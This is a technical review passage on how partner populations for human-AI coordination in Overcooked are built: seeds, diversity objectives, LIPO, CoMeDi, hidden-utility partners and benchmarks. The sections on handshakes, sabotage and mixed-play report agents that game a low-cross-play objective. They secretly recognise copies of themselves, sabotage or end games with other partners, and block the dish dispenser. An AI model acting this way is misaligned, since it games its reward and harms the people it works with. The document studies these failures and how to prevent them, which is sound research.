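Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever has already earned a reward, so a run tends to settle on a convention that is easy to find early in training. The 32 FCP runs shared the same algorithm, network and rewards, including a bonus point for each tomato put in a pot. In Coordination Ring, the seed can easily determine whether the cooks walk clockwise or anticlockwise, because both are equally easy to learn. In Counter Circuit, passing tomatoes across the counter is harder to discover because it takes both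 cooks, whereas one cook can earn the bonus point alone by carrying a tomato to the pot. Most seeds may therefore lead to carrying, however many are run. People come to the kitchen with habits and can think of passing things across without trial and error.

The same bias appears in other games. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) studied games with several stable solutions and found that a standard learning method always reached the same one, which was not the best. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five seeds did about as well with one another as with their own copies. This compatibility is good for driving, but it means that changing the seed did not produce incompatible conventions.

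In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) looked for the problem directly in Overcooked. Nearly all their FCP partners had learned to fetch onions, so the cooperator seldom had to do so in training. When the researchers paired the cooperator with four scripted partners, each with a different style of play, it put no onions in the pots. It scored zero with the least compatible of the four. These partners were not people, however, and a person who never handles onions is probably rarer than one who does a bit of everything.

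Other measurements make seeds look more useful. The *Unifying* paper compared populations of eight agents by how much their actions differed in the same situations. FCP partners averaged 0.309, close to the 0.336 for a method that explicitly rewards variety. But this measure counts any difference in action. Teiletche and colleagues point out that two cooks can take different paths through a kitchen while following the same strategy, such as only carrying onions.

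The shared reward also limits the population, because every FCP partner is at some stage of learning to maximise the number of soups and none has a preference of its own. Strouse and colleagues warned that the method may produce poor partners where the reward does not reflect how people approach a task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later addressed this by rewarding partners for particular actions, such as picking up a tomato.

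### How many partners would be enough?

Suppose two cooks face five independent choices, each with two options: which way to walk round the loop, whether to carry ingredients or pass them, which pot to fill first, whether to fetch a dish before or after the soup is ready, and which cook serves it. This gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Each further choice doubles the number, so ten choices give 1,024.

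Thirty-two runs would not cover the 32 combinations even if every combination were equally likely, because some would come up more than once. The expected number of different combinations is

32 · [1 − (31/32)³²] ≈ 20

so about 12 would be missing. It would take around 130 runs on average to find them all, and about 7,700 runs for ten choices.

Those figures assume that each seed is equally likely to pick either option in each choice. If nine runs in ten take the easier option each time, a partner with two particular harder options appears in only one run in a hundred, and 32 runs will probably include none. A partner with all five harder options appears in one run in 100,000, so faster computers help only to a limited extent.

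However, the cooperator may not need to meet every combination. If it learns to respond to each choice separately, it needs to see only each option and enough mixtures to learn that the choices are independent. If, instead, every partner that walks clockwise in training also passes ingredients across the counter, the cooperator may learn to wait at the counter for anyone who walks clockwise, including a person who intends to carry everything round. Eight well-chosen partners are enough to show any two of the five choices in all four combinations, but researchers can't choose which strategy a random seed will produce.

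Teiletche and colleagues' results support the idea that training with a few distinct partners can provide much of the benefit of training with many. They had a language model write partners with different styles of play, and trained cooperators with one to eight of these partners. With one or two styles, every cooperator failed completely with at least one test partner. Results with the worst test partner improved sharply from three styles onwards, and the average score rose little after four.

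The levelling-off at 32 runs in Strouse and colleagues' own test could therefore mean either that 32 runs already covered the strategies that matter or that further runs mostly repeated the conventions of the first 32. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its only partner was a proxy that blends several people's strategies into one. Strouse and colleagues accepted that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population, and suggested adding a training objective that rewards partners for behaving differently from one another.

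## Partners trained to differ: maximum entropy populations and CoMeDi

Training partners from different random seeds leaves the variety of the population to chance. Researchers have since built variety into the training objective, rewarding partners either for behaving differently from one another or for scoring badly when they play together.

### Rewarding different behaviour

Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compared policies by the whole games they produce. A trajectory τ is the full record of states and actions in one game. Let πᵢ(τ) be the product of the probabilities that policy πᵢ gives to the actions in τ, and let π̄(τ) be the average of that product over all n policies in the population. The diversity term is

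D = (1/n) · Σᵢ E[log(πᵢ(τ) / π̄(τ))]

where Σᵢ adds up over the policies and the games in each expectation come from πᵢ. D is zero when the policies are identical. It reaches its maximum, log n, when no two of them ever produce the same game. The partners and the cooperator π train at the same time, to maximise

Σᵢ [J(π, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)] + J(π, π) + α · D

Each partner therefore has to do well with a copy of itself and with the cooperator while differing from the other partners. The weight α sets how much the difference counts.

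Lupu and colleagues tried this in a matching game with a table of ten rows and ten columns. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both score the number in that cell. Eight of the rows score 1 only with their own column, but column 1 scores 1 with either row 1 or row 2. If the two partners in a population are alike, the cooperator can match them on any cell that scores 1, and separate runs end up on different cells. The diversity term pushes the two partners to choose different rows, and column 1 is the only column that scores 1 with two rows. Cooperators from 50 such runs scored perfectly with one another, while those trained without the term did only slightly better than chance.

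The gain in Hanabi was smaller. Lupu and colleagues found that cooperators trained with a pool of other-play agents averaged 23.66 points with cooperators from other runs, about the same as single other-play agents (23.65). Adding the diversity term raised the average to 24.09. Both experiments tested whether agents from separate runs of the same method could work together, which is the strict form of zero-shot coordination, and neither involved people.

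Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, designed their method for human partners and compared single actions instead of whole games. They used two standard quantities. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy's action probabilities are from another's:

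KL(πᵢ, πⱼ) = Σₐ πᵢ(a | s) · log(πᵢ(a | s) / πⱼ(a | s))

Zhao and colleagues defined population diversity as the average entropy of the policies plus the average KL divergence between all pairs of policies. This is awkward to train with, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population size and the KL divergence has no upper limit. They replaced it with population entropy, the entropy of the average policy π̄(a | s). They proved that population entropy is never larger than population diversity, so raising population entropy raises a lower bound on diversity.

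In training, each agent plays with a copy of itself and receives the reward

r(s, a) − α · log π̄(a | s)

At α = 0.01, the bonus is 0.001 for an action that the population takes 90% of the time and 0.03 for one that it takes 5% of the time. An agent gains by doing what the others seldom do, as long as it loses few soups by doing so. Zhao and colleagues trained five agents this way and, as in FCP, kept an early, a middle and the best checkpoint of each, for a total of 15 partners.

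### Picking the hard partners

A cooperator that trains with all partners equally often can raise its average by perfecting its play with those it already works well with. Zhao and colleagues therefore ranked the partners by their current score with the cooperator, from 1 for the highest score to n for the lowest, and drew partner i with probability

pᵢ = rankᵢ^β / (rank₁^β + … + rankₙ^β)

With β = 0, every partner is equally likely to be chosen. As β grows, training comes closer to maximising the score with the hardest partner. Zhao and colleagues used β = 3, so with 15 partners the hardest plays in 23% of the games and the easiest in about one game in 14,400.

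A low score does not show why a partner is hard to work with. If the five early checkpoints score lowest, this rule gives them 79% of the games, although the cooperator can do little to improve the score with a partner that has barely learned the task.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a guarantee about human partners. Suppose that, in every state, a person's probability of taking each action differs from one particular partner's by a proportion of less than ε. The cooperator's expected score with that person is then more than C · (1 − ε)^T, where C is its score with its worst partner and T is the number of steps in the game. This guarantee is weak in practice. In a 400-step game with ε at 1%, the lower bound is only about 2% of C. The guarantee also assumes that one of the partners plays almost exactly like the person, which is hard to achieve.

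The experimental results were better than the guarantee. When paired with a human proxy, the maximum entropy cooperator scored higher than agents from self-play, population-based training, trajectory diversity and FCP in all five kitchens. Removing either the entropy bonus or the rule for picking hard partners lowered its score. Zhao and colleagues then ran a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which each person played with one agent. They reused the 2019 results for the self-play and population-trained agents. Their cooperator had the highest average score of the agents across the kitchens, about the same as two people playing together. However, they gave FCP only 10 training runs, while Strouse and colleagues had used 32 and found that scores rose with the number of runs up to that point.

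### Different actions, same strategy

Population entropy can be high even when the agents don't follow different conventions. In the two-letter game, a population of one agent that always picks A and one that always picks B picks each letter half the time on average, so its population entropy is log 2, the maximum for two actions. Two agents that both pick letters at random have the same average and therefore the same population entropy, but neither has a convention for a cooperator to learn.

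Zhao and colleagues' measurements show this happening. Overcooked has six actions, so population entropy can be at most log 6, or about 1.79. In Counter Circuit it was 0.99 without the bonus and reached 1.79 at the two highest values of α they tried. Five agents that each always took the same action in a given state could reach at most log 5, or about 1.61, so at those settings the agents must have been acting largely at random. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by using α = 0.01 in four of the kitchens, but the bonus had less effect there. In Coordination Ring, population entropy was slightly lower with the bonus (0.84) than without it (0.88).

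Even definite differences in action, such as which route a cook takes, can be irrelevant to a partner. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that two pairs who differ only in their routes could swap cooks without delivering fewer soups, yet they score as entirely different on a measure based on action probabilities. Lupu and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem. Two policies that differ only in one action at the start of a 400-step game never produce the same trajectory, so D is at its maximum. Their full method has a setting that compares actions over shorter stretches of the game, which reduces the effect of a single difference.

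Sarkar and colleagues built a small game, Blind Bandits, to demonstrate the problem. In the version they tested, each of two players makes three moves, left or right, without seeing the other's. The pair wins a prize S whenever the first player starts with left and the second ends with left. It wins a different prize, G, only when the first player starts with right, the second ends with right, and every other move is left. Of the 64 possible sequences, 16 win S and one wins G. All policies that win S work with one another, so a useful population of two would contain one policy for each prize. ADAP, a method that rewards differences in action probabilities, almost always produced two policies that won S, because two such policies can still differ in the four moves that do not affect the result.

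The choice between these measures may not matter much. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) trains a population of cooperators alongside a population of partners. It replaced an action-level diversity term with trajectory diversity and obtained similar scores.

### Rewarding partners for failing with each other

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, used the task's own reward to decide which differences count. Their method, LIPO, trains each policy πᵢ in a population to maximise

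J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − λ · max J(πᵢ, πⱼ)

where the maximum is over all the other policies πⱼ. The first term is the self-play score. The second subtracts the cross-play score with whichever other policy suits πᵢ best, multiplied by a weight λ. Two cooks who differ only in their routes score well together, so the objective gives them little credit for the difference.

Sarkar and colleagues tried the same idea in Blind Bandits, with a weight of 1. Once the first policy wins S, a second policy that also wins S scores S − S = 0, and one that wins G scores G − 0 = G. Their second policy consistently learned to win G.

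Low cross-play shows that two policies differ, but compatible policies may also differ in ways that matter a little. Charakorn and colleagues therefore added a smaller term to LIPO that makes each policy vary its behaviour with a hidden variable. LIPO still produced some repetition. In a version of Overcooked with several salads, a single run produced eight agents, including two that preferred tomato and carrot salad and two that preferred chopped lettuce.

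### Handshakes and sabotage

The LIPO objective has a flaw: two policies can get a low cross-play score without cooking differently. Suppose an existing policy scores 200 points with its copy, and λ is 0.5. For a new policy that cooks exactly the same way, the objective is 200 − 0.5 · 200 = 100. If the new policy also begins each game with a signal that only its copy will answer, and stops cooking if no answer comes, the cross-play score drops to 0. The signal takes time, so the self-play score drops to 180, but the objective rises to 180.

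Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. In their example, one cook puts a dish in an odd place on the counter. A copy of that cook would pick it up, but any other partner keeps fetching onions. If the dish isn't picked up, the first cook sabotages the rest of the game. This doesn't lower the self-play score, because in self-play the partner always picks up the dish.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) found the same behaviour in the card game. Policies trained for low cross-play scores learned to identify whether they were playing with a copy of themselves. Sarkar and colleagues report that some then deliberately played useless cards to end the game early.

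A cooperator can earn points with such a partner only by learning its signal, which no person will give or expect. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have an incentive to act against anyone who behaves differently, and may therefore be unsuitable as partners for people. They hoped that a cooperator trained with these agents would instead learn to go along with whatever its partner was doing.

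### Mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, adds a third term to discourage handshakes. It trains conventions one at a time, starting with ordinary self-play, and freezes each one when it is finished. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that this is more stable than training all the agents at once, as LIPO does. For each new policy πₙ, CoMeDi finds the earlier policy π\* that scores best with it and maximises

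J(πₙ, πₙ) − α · J(πₙ, π\*) + β · M(πₙ, π\*)

The first two terms do the same job as in LIPO. M is the score in mixed-play, which works as follows:

1. Pick a random time step in the game.
2. Until that step, choose each player's action at random from πₙ or π\*, and ignore the rewards.
3. From that step on, let πₙ control both players, and count the rewards in its favour.

A policy may now find the dish left untouched on the counter when its partner is a copy of itself. If it spoils the game whenever the dish is there, it loses points in step 3, so it does better to keep cooking.

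Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in Balance Beam, a two-move game on a line of five spaces. Both players must move one or two spaces each turn, and they score a point if they land on the same space, so a perfect score is 2. If either steps off the line, the game ends with a large penalty. The first convention tended to break ties by moving right. The table shows the second convention's results, including its score with a scripted player who breaks ties by moving left.

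| β | With its copy | With the first convention | Cross-play games in which a player steps off the line | With the scripted left-moving player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, players using the second convention sometimes lost on purpose. With β at 1, they overcorrected and played exactly like the first convention in 24% of games. Sarkar and colleagues add that mixed-play works only if a handshake carries a penalty. Otherwise, players can repeat it at every step, including after the switch to self-play.

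Mixed-play does not always prevent sabotage in Overcooked either. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, used CoMeDi in Cramped Room and got policies that scored 220 with their copies and 2 with each other. The low score suggested two very different conventions, but in cross-play the agents just stood in front of the dish dispenser so that their partner could not serve anything. Lauffer and colleagues' own method requires every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out pure obstruction. Their policies scored 240 both with copies and with each other. (GOAT, another system from 2025, limits its search for hard partners to those that a generative model can produce.)

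Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room allows very little variation in strategy, but another of their results complicates this. In the same kitchen, they found a partner that scored only 4.6 with a self-play agent because it walked anticlockwise and the agent expected both cooks to go clockwise. Walking anticlockwise is a workable convention, so a cross-play score close to zero can come from either sabotage or incompatible conventions, and researchers have to watch the games to find out which.

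### Twenty-five people in Coordination Ring

Sarkar and colleagues recruited 25 people online and had each of them play two 40-second games with every agent, first in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. The order of the agents was random. All the agents except a plain self-play agent had learned from a population of eight conventions. They trained in self-play while also imitating the actions of all eight, whereas the standard recipe trains a best response to the population. The table gives the average number of soups in Coordination Ring.

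| Agent | With people | With its copy, in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.47 |
| ADAP (different action probabilities) | 2.24 | 1.90 |
| Low cross-play, no mixed-play | 2.48 | 3.06 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 5.36 |

CoMeDi's lead over each of the others was significant (p < 0.001). The third and fourth agents differ only in whether their partners trained with mixed-play, so comparing them gives the best evidence that mixed-play helped. It is less clear how it helped, because the CoMeDi agent also did far better than the others when paired with a copy of itself. Part of its lead with people may therefore come from cooking better rather than adapting better.

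According to the paper's abstract, CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance. This claim is based on a reference score of 3.25 soups from eight other people, who each played in person with an expert trained to adapt to different styles. CoMeDi scored higher, but the difference is only just significant (p = 0.045), and the two groups of people played under different conditions. The eight had played with all the AI agents before they met the expert, which if anything would have raised the expert's score. In Cramped Room, CoMeDi averaged 4.72 soups and beat the expert more clearly (p < 0.0001).

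Sarkar and colleagues also tested whether people used different conventions. They trained a classifier to match 5,000 moments from the CoMeDi agent's games with people in Coordination Ring to the eight conventions in its population. For 2,349 of these moments, the classifier gave one convention a probability above 50%. Half of those matched convention 1, a quarter convention 3 and 15% convention 8, while three of the eight conventions hardly appeared. Convention 1 was the most frequent for 20 of the 25 people, convention 8 for three and convention 3 for two, though nobody kept to a single convention throughout.

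Sarkar and colleagues take this as evidence that people vary and that CoMeDi found several human-like conventions. But most people in this kitchen were closest to convention 1, the ordinary self-play policy that CoMeDi starts from and the only one trained without a diversity term. The classifier could also choose only among the eight conventions, so it would not have revealed a human convention that the population lacked. The results differed in Cramped Room, where 16 people were closest to convention 5, eight to convention 2 and one to convention 6.

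The agent's weaknesses came partly from how it learned from the population. It had no memory, and one participant complained that it sometimes broke the flow the two had settled into. In Cramped Room, some agents would pick up an onion and wait for the person to fetch a dish. If the person didn't, the agent stood still, because none of the conventions it had imitated included that situation.

### Strategies that the search leaves out

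Liang and colleagues later built a harder kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, in which cooks can make tomato soup as well as onion soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a pot. They found that CoMeDi's population never used tomatoes, even though making tomato soup is a very different strategy from making onion soup, and that its cooperator did badly with people in this kitchen. They explain that playing the two strategies together can lead to a state from which the cooks cannot recover, which CoMeDi's objective penalises.

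Mixed-play is the likely cause, because the term that protects against sabotage can also penalise a convention that is genuinely different. Suppose the population already has an onion convention, any new convention scores 100 with its copy, and the weights are those that Sarkar and colleagues used in Overcooked, α = 0.5 and β = 1. A second onion convention might score 60 with the first and 50 in mixed-play, for a total of 100 − 0.5 × 60 + 50 = 120. A tomato convention would score 0 with the first, but it might score only 10 in mixed-play, because the opening phase would often leave both ingredients in one pot. Its total would be 110, so the second onion convention would be preferred even though it adds much less to the population.

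Leaving out mixed-play does not solve the problem. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) analyzes a game in which teammates may head for any of four corners. A population with one policy for each corner has a LIPO value of 36 − 48α, where α is the weight on cross-play. A population with two policies for each of two corners and none for the others has a value of 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. A cooperator trained with the second population gets no practice with teammates who head for the missing corners.

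Researchers still see partner variety as a bottleneck. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* lists it among the limits on its own cooperators' performance. But a derivation by Sarkar and colleagues shows that variety alone is the wrong target. They start from the goal that every partner the cooperator might meet should have a good match in the population, and show that adding a convention πₙ improves the population by at least

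p(πₙ) · [J(πₙ, πₙ) − max J(πₙ, π\*)]

where p(πₙ) is the probability that a new partner will play that way. CoMeDi's objective keeps the part in brackets and drops p(πₙ), since estimating it would require data from people. A convention that nobody would ever use has a p(πₙ) of zero and is worthless to a cooperator, but it can still get full credit in training. Trajectory diversity, population entropy and LIPO have no such factor either. They all measure how far the agents are from one another, and none of them measures how close any agent is to a person.

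## Partners with preferences of their own: Hidden-utility Self-Play

Self-play partners all learn to maximise the same score, whereas people may also have a favourite recipe or a job they avoid. Yu, Gao and colleagues argue in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that this difference explains why cooperators trained with self-play partners fail with some people. Their method, Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each simulated partner its own reward.

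Yu and colleagues give the example of a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Both soups earn 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup scores more over a whole game. When the researchers trained an FCP population in this kitchen, every partner made only onion soup, so the cooperator learned to handle only onions. If a person starts a tomato soup, the cooperator adds an onion to the pot, making a mixed soup that earns nothing.

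### A hidden reward

In HSP's version of the game, the cooperator maximises the game's score while its partner maximises a hidden reward that only the partner can see. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can increase its own reward by changing only its own policy.

Yu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. Hidden rewards can therefore in principle produce any way of playing, as long as the player does not adapt to the other cook. But the proof constructs the reward from the policy, giving each action in each state its own value, so it does not show which rewards describe real people.

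To make the search manageable, they considered only rewards that are weighted sums of game events:

R(s, a, b) = w₁ · φ₁(s, a, b) + w₂ · φ₂(s, a, b) + … + wₘ · φₘ(s, a, b)

Here s is the state of the kitchen, and a and b are the two cooks' actions. The term φₖ is 1 if event k happens at that step and 0 otherwise. The weight wₖ is positive for an event the partner likes and negative for one it dislikes. Events include taking an onion from the dispenser, putting it in a pot and delivering a soup. The points for a completed order also have a weight, either 0 or 1.

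A partner in Distant Tomato might have a weight of 10 for putting a tomato in a pot, −10 for putting in an onion, and 0 for everything else, including the score. In this example, the other cook does all the serving, and the pair has time to make either six onion soups or four tomato soups.

| Plan | Game score | Partner's hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Six onion soups (18 onions) | 6 × 20 = 120 | 18 × (−10) = −180 |
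| Four tomato soups (12 tomatoes) | 4 × 20 = 80 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play would choose the onion soups, but this partner makes tomato soup. Although the partner gets no reward for serving, it needs the other cook because a full pot has no room for more tomatoes until someone empties it. A cooperator that trains with this partner loses points whenever it adds an onion to a tomato soup, so it has a reason to learn to help.

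### From weights to a population

The full method has five steps:

1. For each event, pick a weight at random from a short list, such as −10, 0 and 10.
2. Train a partner to maximise the resulting hidden reward, alongside a second policy that maximises the game's score. Do this for 36 sets of weights.
3. Keep 18 of the 36 partners, chosen to differ as much as possible in the events that occur in their games.
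4. Add 18 partners from maximum entropy training: an early, a middle and a final checkpoint from each of six runs.
5. Train a cooperator with memory to maximise the game's score with partners drawn at random from these 36.

Step 3 is there because different weights often lead to the same behaviour. The distance between partners i and j is

d(i, j) = Σₖ cₖ · |Nₖ(i) − Nₖ(j)|

where Nₖ(i) is the average number of times event k occurs in partner i's games. The factor cₖ is one divided by the highest such average for any partner, which keeps frequent events from dominating the sum. The selection starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds the one with the largest total distance from those already chosen.

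Yu and colleagues tested these choices with a human proxy in Counter Circuit. Averaged over the two starting positions, the full method scored 107, compared with 84 when they kept all 36 biased partners alongside the 18 from maximum entropy training, and 97 when they used the 36 biased partners alone. They conclude that both filtering and the maximum entropy partners help. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is less certain, because adding the maximum entropy partners to the unfiltered 36 lowered the score from 97 to 84.

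These varied partners also make the cooperator harder to train. With only 50 or 100 parallel games per update, training became unstable and broke down in three of the five kitchens, so the team used 300.

### Scripted partners and sixty people

The kitchens were Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit, Distant Tomato and Many Orders, which has three pots and three recipes. The competing cooperators were trained with FCP, maximum entropy training or trajectory diversity, each with 36 partners.

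HSP was ahead with human proxies only in Asymmetric Advantages, though proxies were available only for the three onion kitchens. The clearest difference came in Distant Tomato, with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots. HSP averaged 278 points with it, while its rivals averaged between 16 and 23. HSP had not trained with this script, but tomato placement was one of the weighted events, so the test was close to the case the team had designed the method for.

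For the human trial, Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each kitchen. More than 90% had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played freely with the four agents and ranked them by helpfulness. They then played 24 games, three with each agent from each starting position, aiming for the highest score. The researchers slowed the agents down because people in earlier tests had disliked partners that were too fast for them to contribute much. The table gives the average scores from the second stage, with the two starting positions combined.

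| Kitchen | FCP | Maximum entropy | Trajectory diversity | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

HSP had no advantage in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method. The rivals rarely spoiled a tomato soup there, with about 0.4 wrong placements per game against 0.2 for HSP. HSP was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot, which it did 1.4 times per game. This did not raise its score, probably because people trying to score well can switch to onions when their partner insists on them. Yu and colleagues raise this possibility, which is why they looked at the agents' behaviour as well as the scores. A scripted tomato cook can't switch, so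 the test with the script greatly overstated the difference HSP would make to people's scores.

The gains in the other two kitchens are more convincing. In Many Orders, HSP took 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, compared with 1.3 to 2.0 for the other agents. In Counter Circuit, it served about one more soup per game than the best rival and passed onions across the counter more often. The hidden rewards may have produced this convention even though none of them is specifically for passing onions. A partner rewarded for taking onions but penalized for putting them in pots has to put each one down elsewhere before it can take another, and the cooperator can then learn to pick it up.

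The team treated participants' opinions as a more basic measure than scores, because someone with a strong preference may play a low-scoring strategy, so scores may not fully show the difference between agents. To compare two agents, they subtracted the share of participants who ranked the second above the first from the share who ranked the first above the second. People clearly preferred HSP in four kitchens, including Distant Tomato, but ranked the maximum entropy agent higher in Coordination Ring.

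Maximum entropy training also beat HSP in that kitchen in a later trial. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people play eight consecutive rounds with each agent in Coordination Ring. HSP averaged 40.5 points and the maximum entropy agent 53.0. Their own agent, a transformer that conditions on its last five games with a partner, averaged 63.5. It had learned by imitating policies trained as best responses to 36 of HSP's partners, so those partners could be used to train a better agent than HSP's own cooperator. But playing consecutive rounds with the same person favours an agent that remembers earlier rounds, and part of the lead may come from that practice.

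### Who chooses the events?

The main objection to HSP is that a designer has to list the events, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge takes knowledge of the task. If nobody lists an event, the search has no direct way to produce a partner who cares about it. A weighted sum also has trouble with preferences about order or timing. Someone who likes to fetch a dish only after the soup is ready picks up as many dishes as someone who fetches it early, so the designer would need a separate event for each habit.

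This is a modest burden in a kitchen, where there are few objects, a cook can do only a few things with each, and one list serves for every partner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *ZSC-Eval* that writing a reward takes much less work than programming a partner's behaviour by hand, since reinforcement learning then finds the policy. They also accept that events are hard to list exhaustively. The reply is therefore strongest for small, familiar tasks and weakens as tasks become more open-ended.

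Naming an event does not guarantee the behaviour the designer had in mind, either. Teiletche and colleagues turned each of their language model's styles of play into two partners, one run by code that chose its actions directly and one trained with a reward function. An AI model that judged the games found the intended behaviour in 63% of the Overcooked games with coded partners and 41% of those with reward-trained partners. A language model wrote these rewards, whereas HSP uses weighted sums, but both approaches rely on the policy learning to earn its reward in the intended way.

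HSP also does not estimate how common each preference is. In the onion kitchens, the weight on the score is 0 in half the draws on average, and the weight on delivering a soup is −10 in half. About a quarter of the sampled partners therefore gain nothing from a completed order and lose reward by delivering one. In Distant Tomato, a partner can earn 10 points for adding an ingredient that makes a soup worthless. Few people who are trying to cook together would have such preferences. Sarkar and colleagues left the same gap in CoMeDi when they dropped the probability that a new partner would follow a given convention.

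### The same partners as a test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues turned preference-weighted partners into a benchmark for cooperators, and made the preferences milder. Each partner keeps some weight on the game's own reward, to discourage sabotage, and has at most three other weighted events. The team trained up to 194 candidates per kitchen, each together with a best response, and discarded any pair that could not deliver a soup. (A later system, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), used 24 partners of this kind to train a generative model.)

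They then chose up to 30 test partners by comparing the best responses to each candidate, since two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. A cook who loves fetching onions and one who hates touching dishes both need someone to dish up and serve, so a test that included both would measure the same skill twice.

To measure this, they recorded how often each event occurred in a best response's games and wrote the counts as a vector θᵢ. The matrix K holds the dot products Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, and its determinant is the best-response diversity of the set. With two best responses whose vectors have length 1, the determinant is

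1 × 1 − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

For two partners, the determinant is 0 if they do the same things in the same proportions and 1 if they have no events in common. For θ₁ = (1, 0) and θ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), it is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The selection program draws many subsets, favouring those with larger determinants, and keeps the best one. The team also added earlier checkpoints of the chosen partners to vary the partners' skill.

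The benchmark divides a cooperator's score with each partner by the best response's score with the same partner. If a best response serves ten soups with a capable partner and two with a stubborn one, a cooperator that serves five and one respectively gets 0.5 for both. A plain average of soups would mostly reflect the score with the capable partner.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked seven methods in nine Overcooked kitchens, repeating the ranking at three population sizes for the methods that use a population. HSP came first in 48% of the rankings and maximum entropy training in 30%, while self-play came last in 81%. The methods differed little in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where even self-play did well, so results from those two kitchens are weak evidence about coordination with strangers. Adding recipes widened the differences between methods.

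The methods also fell further short of the best response with the more skilled half of the test partners, and larger populations helped less with that half. The researchers suggest that current methods do not produce enough different experts. Adding weak checkpoints, which helped FCP greatly, would not add to the variety of experts.

Of the 152 people recruited to check the benchmark, 145 provided valid data. Each person played one round with each of seven agents in two kitchens. The table shows how closely the ranking of five methods with each kind of simulated partner matched the ranking with people. A value of 1 means the order was identical.

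| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The advantage over the human proxy comes entirely from Counter Circuit, where HSP ranked first with people but third with the proxy. With only five methods, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1, so these figures are encouraging but rest on very few comparisons. The team also plotted how often events occurred in different partners' games and found that their test partners varied more than human proxies or self-play agents did. This variety doesn't show that the test partners resemble people.

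The benchmark may also favour HSP, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues made the test partners much as HSP makes its training partners. Cloned-partner agents have a similar advantage when researchers test them with a human proxy. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked second and FCP third on the benchmark, but their order was reversed in the trial with people.

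## GAMMA: how a generative model of partners is trained and used

Diversity objectives and hidden rewards both produce a fixed set of partners, so the cooperator gets no practice with strategies missing from that set. Liang and colleagues recorded games played by such a set, fitted a generative model to the recordings and trained the cooperator with new partners drawn from the model. Their method, Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation (GAMMA), also works with recordings of people. In a trial with 80 people, it improved performance whether the model was fitted to simulated partners' games or to people's.

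The basic version has five steps:

1. Train a partner population with an existing method, such as FCP or maximum entropy training.
2. Have its members play one another, and record 100,000 joint games.
3. Train a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the recordings. This consists of an encoder, which turns a stretch of play into a vector z, and a decoder, which turns z back into actions.
4. Freeze the VAE. At the start of each training game, draw a random z and let the decoder play the partner with that z until the game ends.
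5. Train the cooperator by reinforcement learning to score well with these partners.

### A partner with a hidden variable

The vector z is a latent variable, which means that it is not in the recordings and its value for each stretch of play has to be inferred during training. Liang and colleagues treat a person as a policy μ_z, which gives the probability of each action based on z and the play so far. They interpret z as the person's strategy, intention, experience or style, but no designer decides what each number in it means.

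The cooperator π should then maximise

E[J(π, μ_z)], with z drawn from a distribution p(z)

This objective averages J over every value of z, weighted by p(z), rather than over the standard recipe's m partners, so the number of possible partners has no limit.

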